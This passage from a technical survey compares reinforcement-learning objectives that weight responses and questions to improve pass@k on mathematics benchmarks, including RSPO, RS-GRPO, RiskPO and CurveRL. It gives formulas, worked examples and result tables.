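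For max@k, the corresponding weight is $k$ times the average amount by which a response raises the maximum reward of $k-1$ others. This weight is the transformed reward $h$ for best-of-$k$. In a sample without ties, the $k-1$ lowest responses get zero weight and all others get positive weight.

Zhang, Gao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, with 16 responses per problem and $k$ set to 2, 4 or 8. RSPO beat the hitchhiking method on all five benchmarks, and the hitchhiking method got worse as $k$ grew. RSPO tended to do best when training and testing used the same $k$. The pattern held for a 7-billion-parameter model, and on two newer benchmarks that the model could not have seen in pretraining. With $k=4$, accuracy generally improved as the number of responses per problem rose from 4 to 32. Zhang, Gao and colleagues recommend sampling at least $2k$ responses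 per problem.

Researchers disagree about whether wrong responses should get zero or negative weight. Zhang, Gao and colleagues argue that avoiding negative weights makes training more stable. Jiang and colleagues found the opposite when they tested a pass@k method by Walder and Karkhanis, which weights right and wrong answers as RSPO does, apart from the constant factor $k$. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Walder and Karkhanis's method reached an average pass@1 of 16.7% and a pass@32 of 36.6%. A method by Mahdavi and colleagues, which aims at the same gradient but subtracts a baseline, reached 20.4% and 42.3%. Jiang and colleagues attribute the rapid loss of variety in the responses from Walder and Karkhanis's method to its lack of negative advantages.

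RSPO's main comparisons don't show whether the lack of negative weight on wrong responses matters, because the rival methods lacked it too. However, Zhang, Gao and colleagues found that GRPO, which uses negative advantages, performed much like the plain policy gradient. A developer can avoid the question by subtracting a baseline, as OrderGrad does. If one of eight responses is correct, OrderGrad's estimate for the best of four gives the correct response an advantage of 4 and each wrong one −0.57.

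### An exponential objective

Jiang and colleagues use the entropic risk measure with a negative $\lambda$ instead of a fixed number of draws. Their method, RS-GRPO, replaces GRPO's advantage with

$$A_i = \frac{1}{|\lambda|}\left(\frac{e^{|\lambda|r_i}}{\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{|\lambda|r_j}} - 1\right),$$

where $N$ is the number of responses to the question. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, this becomes the reward minus the group mean. As $|\lambda|$ grows, the objective approaches the maximum reward.

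On a hard question, where only one of 16 responses is correct, RS-GRPO with $\lambda=-2$ gives the correct response an advantage of 2.14 and each wrong one −0.14, compared with 0.94 and −0.06 under the mean objective. On an easy question, where 15 of the 16 are correct, it gives each correct response 0.03 and the wrong one −0.43, compared with 0.06 and −0.94 under the mean. RS-GRPO therefore more than doubles the influence of the hard question and roughly halves that of the easy one. Its advantages don't vanish when only a few responses fail, as those from a pass@k estimate do.

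The exponential is riskier with a learned reward model. If four responses have rewards of −4, 0, 1 and 3, their advantages at $\lambda=-2$ are −0.50, −0.50, −0.46 and 1.46. Training discourages the acceptable response with reward 1 almost as strongly as the terrible one with reward −4. If the reward model scored the last response 3 by mistake, training reinforces only that response.

Jiang and colleagues tested RS-GRPO on five models and six mathematics benchmarks. The table gives average pass@1 and pass@32 for the settings with a complete comparison.

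| Model | Training questions | Before training (%) | GRPO (%) | RS-GRPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | DeepMath-103K | 6.7 / 30.5 | 21.4 / 37.5 | 21.3 / 42.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | DeepMath-103K | 4.9 / 28.7 | 26.6 / 45.3 | 28.6 / 48.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | DAPO-17K | 4.9 / 28.7 | 24.5 / 40.0 | 26.4 / 44.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Math12K | 4.9 / 28.7 | 23.7 / 41.8 | 24.8 / 43.4 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Math12K | 14.8 / 38.4 | 27.7 / 48.1 | 30.3 / 53.1 |

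RS-GRPO raised pass@32 by 1.6 to 5 points over GRPO in these settings, and pass@1 stayed level or rose. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DeepMath-103K, Mahdavi and colleagues' method had a higher pass@32 than RS-GRPO, at 51.0%, but a lower pass@1, at 26.2% compared with 28.6%. Jiang and colleagues attribute RS-GRPO's better pass@1 to the weight it keeps on questions the policy already answers well.

The results were weaker for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct. RS-GRPO beat GRPO on both but scored below the untrained model when $k$ was large. On MATH500, Llama's pass@32 was 89.6% before training, 78.4% after GRPO and 83.8% after RS-GRPO. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the best policy may be too far from where these models start. A risk-seeking objective can increase the influence of a rare success only if that success appears in the sample.

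They also compared success rates on individual questions for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. On 8% of questions, the success rate rose from zero under GRPO to as much as 0.4 under RS-GRPO, while 3% changed in the opposite direction. Another 3% went from always correct to a success rate between 0.6 and 1, while 1% showed the reverse. RS-GRPO thus solved more questions at least occasionally, but made some new mistakes on easy ones, which lower pass@1 but barely affect pass@32. Of the strengths they tried, $\lambda=-2$ gave the best balance. Changing $\lambda$ during training, or setting it separately for hard and easy questions, did not improve pass@1.

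### Why both tails can favour hard questions

RSPO and RS-GRPO emphasise the upper tail of rewards, and both kept responses more varied than training on the mean did. *RiskPO* recommends emphasising the lower tail for the same purpose and warns that a risk-seeking objective makes responses lose variety faster. The two recommendations concern different rankings, so they don't necessarily contradict each other. RS-GRPO ranks responses to one question, and its upper tail on a hard question contains the rare successes. RiskPO ranks results from different questions, and its lower tail is supposed to contain results from questions that the policy can't yet answer.

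Pass@k is risk-seeking over the responses to one question but risk-averse over success rates across questions. Its function $g$ is concave, and a concave distortion of the responses to one question is risk-seeking. Averaging $g(p(x))$ over questions uses $g$ as a utility function for success rates, and a concave utility function is risk-averse. For example, if one policy answers each of two questions correctly half the time, and another always solves one and never the other, both have a mean success rate of 0.5. Their average pass@2 is 0.75 and 0.5 respectively, so pass@2 favours the policy that can solve both questions.

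Extra weight on hard questions also helps to preserve variety. The usual measure of variety is entropy, the average of $-\log\pi(y\mid x)$ over the policy's own responses. *RiskPO* shows that a small step of size $\eta$ under a standard idealised update changes it by approximately

$$-\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}_{y\sim\pi}\big(\log\pi(y\mid x),\,A(x,y)\big).$$

Entropy falls if likely responses tend to have high advantages and rises if they tend to have low ones. Suppose a question has only two responses, one right and one wrong. Raising the success rate from 0.1 to 0.2 increases the entropy from 0.33 to 0.50, but raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 lowers the entropy from 0.33 to 0.20. Training on hard questions moves probability away from a likely wrong answer, while training on easy ones concentrates it further on the right answer.

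*RiskPO* then proves that its objective reduces entropy no faster than the mean does if the policy gives higher probability to responses with the very highest and very lowest rewards. A model favours the lowest-reward responses when it is confidently wrong. The supporting data show this pattern across questions with different success rates, but the theorem concerns responses to a single prompt. When the answers to one question are either right or wrong, any distortion measure only rescales the covariance, so it can slow the loss of entropy but not reverse it.

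### Bundles of questions

RiskPO scores questions in bundles, because a single score of 0 or 1 gives little information about where a result lies in a distribution. It takes five questions, samples ten responses to each, and forms ten bundles, each with one response to each question. A bundle's score is its number of correct answers. RiskPO keeps running estimates of the 0.2 and 0.8 quantiles of these scores. A gain in score has a weight of 1.5 below the lower quantile, 1 between the quantiles and 0 above the upper one. All five responses in a bundle get the same advantage.

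The weight of a question depends on the other questions in its bundle, not on its own difficulty. If the quantiles are at scores of 1 and 4, the advantages for scores of 0 to 5 are −4.5, −3, −2, −1, 0 and 0. A hard question then gets no weight if the policy always answers the other four correctly, because a correct answer only raises the score from 4 to 5. The same question gets a weight of 1.5 if the policy always gets the other four wrong, because a correct answer raises the score from 0 to 1.

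These differences cancel over many random bundles. A random response to a random question is correct with probability $\bar p$, the average success rate over all questions, so the number of correct answers to five independently chosen questions has a distribution that depends only on $\bar p$. For example, bundle scores have the same distribution whether the policy solves every question half the time or always solves half the questions and never solves the rest. Any increasing measure of the bundle score rises only when $\bar p$ rises, so before clipping its expected gradient points in the same direction as the gradient of the ordinary mean.

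RiskPO's aim of favouring hard questions is compatible with RS-GRPO's, but random bundles don't achieve it on average. RiskPO's effect on entropy would therefore have to come from something else, such as noise, clipping or the size and sign of the advantages. Its formula gives no response a positive advantage. Making the responses that the policy has just sampled less likely spreads probability over others, which could help to preserve variety. This would fit the rapid loss of variety that Jiang and colleagues saw when no advantage was negative.

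RiskPO still performed better in the experiments. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, its average pass@1 over six difficult mathematics benchmarks was 46.7%, compared with 40.4% for GRPO and 43.9% for DAPO, an improved version of GRPO. About 60% of the lead over DAPO comes from two benchmarks of 30 problems each, on which RiskPO solved three more problems in total than DAPO. RiskPO also leads GRPO in the learning curves for pass@8 and pass@16, by a wider margin than at pass@1.

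In tests on easier problems, a version of RiskPO that emphasised the upper tail of bundle scores lost entropy quickly. Its accuracy on the MATH dataset rose from 52% to 54%, while the normal version's rose to 56%. With bundles of five, RiskPO averaged 68.3% on the two easier benchmarks, compared with 65.8% without bundling and 66.6% for GRPO. Bundling evidently matters, but separating its effect from that of the risk measure would require a run with bundles and a plain average score.

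### Ranking questions by success rate

CurveRL, the method that Sun, Zhao and colleagues propose, ranks questions directly. It estimates each question's success rate from eight responses and compares it with the rates from the previous ten batches. Let $F_{\mathrm{ref}}(p)$ be the share of those recent questions with a success rate of at most $p$, and let $f_{\mathrm{ref}}$ be the corresponding density. The objective is the average of $\log F_{\mathrm{ref}}(p(x))$, and the weight on a question is

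$$w(x) = \frac{f_{\mathrm{ref}}(p(x))}{F_{\mathrm{ref}}(p(x))}.$$

A question gets more weight if its success rate ranks low, which makes the denominator smaller, or if many questions share that rate, which makes the numerator larger. Suppose 40% of recent questions had a success rate of 1/8, 20% had 2/8 and 10% had 3/8. Their weights are in the proportions 0.4/0.4, 0.2/0.6 and 0.1/0.7, or 1, 0.33 and 0.14. MaxRL's weights for the same three rates would always be in the proportions 1, 0.5 and 0.33, regardless of the other questions' success rates.

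The ranking must use earlier batches because ranks within the current distribution can't improve on average. If every question became easier, each would keep its rank. InfAlign avoids a similar problem by ranking responses under a fixed reference policy.

Sun, Zhao and colleagues call the logarithm risk-seeking because it emphasises hard questions. In the terms used above, however, it is risk-averse about questions, since it is a concave function of their ranks. The paper also connects the logarithm with the entropic measure. As $|\lambda|$ grows, the entropic factor for right and wrong answers approaches $1/(|\lambda|\,p)$, so RS-GRPO with a very large $|\lambda|$ would weight questions in the same proportions as maximising the average of $\log p$.

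They trained two Qwen3 models on about 53,000 mathematics problems and changed only the weights on questions. The table gives averages over five benchmarks.

| Method | 1.7B model, pass@1 (%) | 1.7B model, pass@64 (%) | 4B model, pass@1 (%) | 4B model, pass@64 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 12.5 | 33.8 | 16.5 | 41.4 |
| GRPO | 16.1 | 32.6 | 25.1 | 43.7 |
| MaxRL | 16.9 | 37.7 | 26.4 | 48.7 |
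| CurveRL | 17.1 | 39.9 | 26.7 | 53.4 |

GRPO raised the smaller model's pass@1 but lowered its pass@64. CurveRL had the highest average on both measures, though it led MaxRL in pass@1 by only 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points. Sun, Zhao and colleagues report pass@64 gains of 5.9% and 9.7%, which are relative to MaxRL's scores and amount to 2.2 and 4.7 percentage points. CurveRL's results depend somewhat on how many earlier batches it uses. On a slightly different set of five benchmarks, the smaller model's pass@64 was 42.3% with one batch, 44.5% with ten and 42.5% with fifty.

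Pass@64 counts a question as solved if at least one of 64 responses is correct, which helps a user only if something can identify that response. Majority voting, which returns the most common final answer, needs no checker. With 2,048 responses per question from the smaller model, majority voting was correct on 78.8% of MATH-500 problems after CurveRL, 77.2% after MaxRL and 74.6% after GRPO. Voting works when correct responses agree on a short final answer, so it can't choose among 64 essays or pieces of medical advice.
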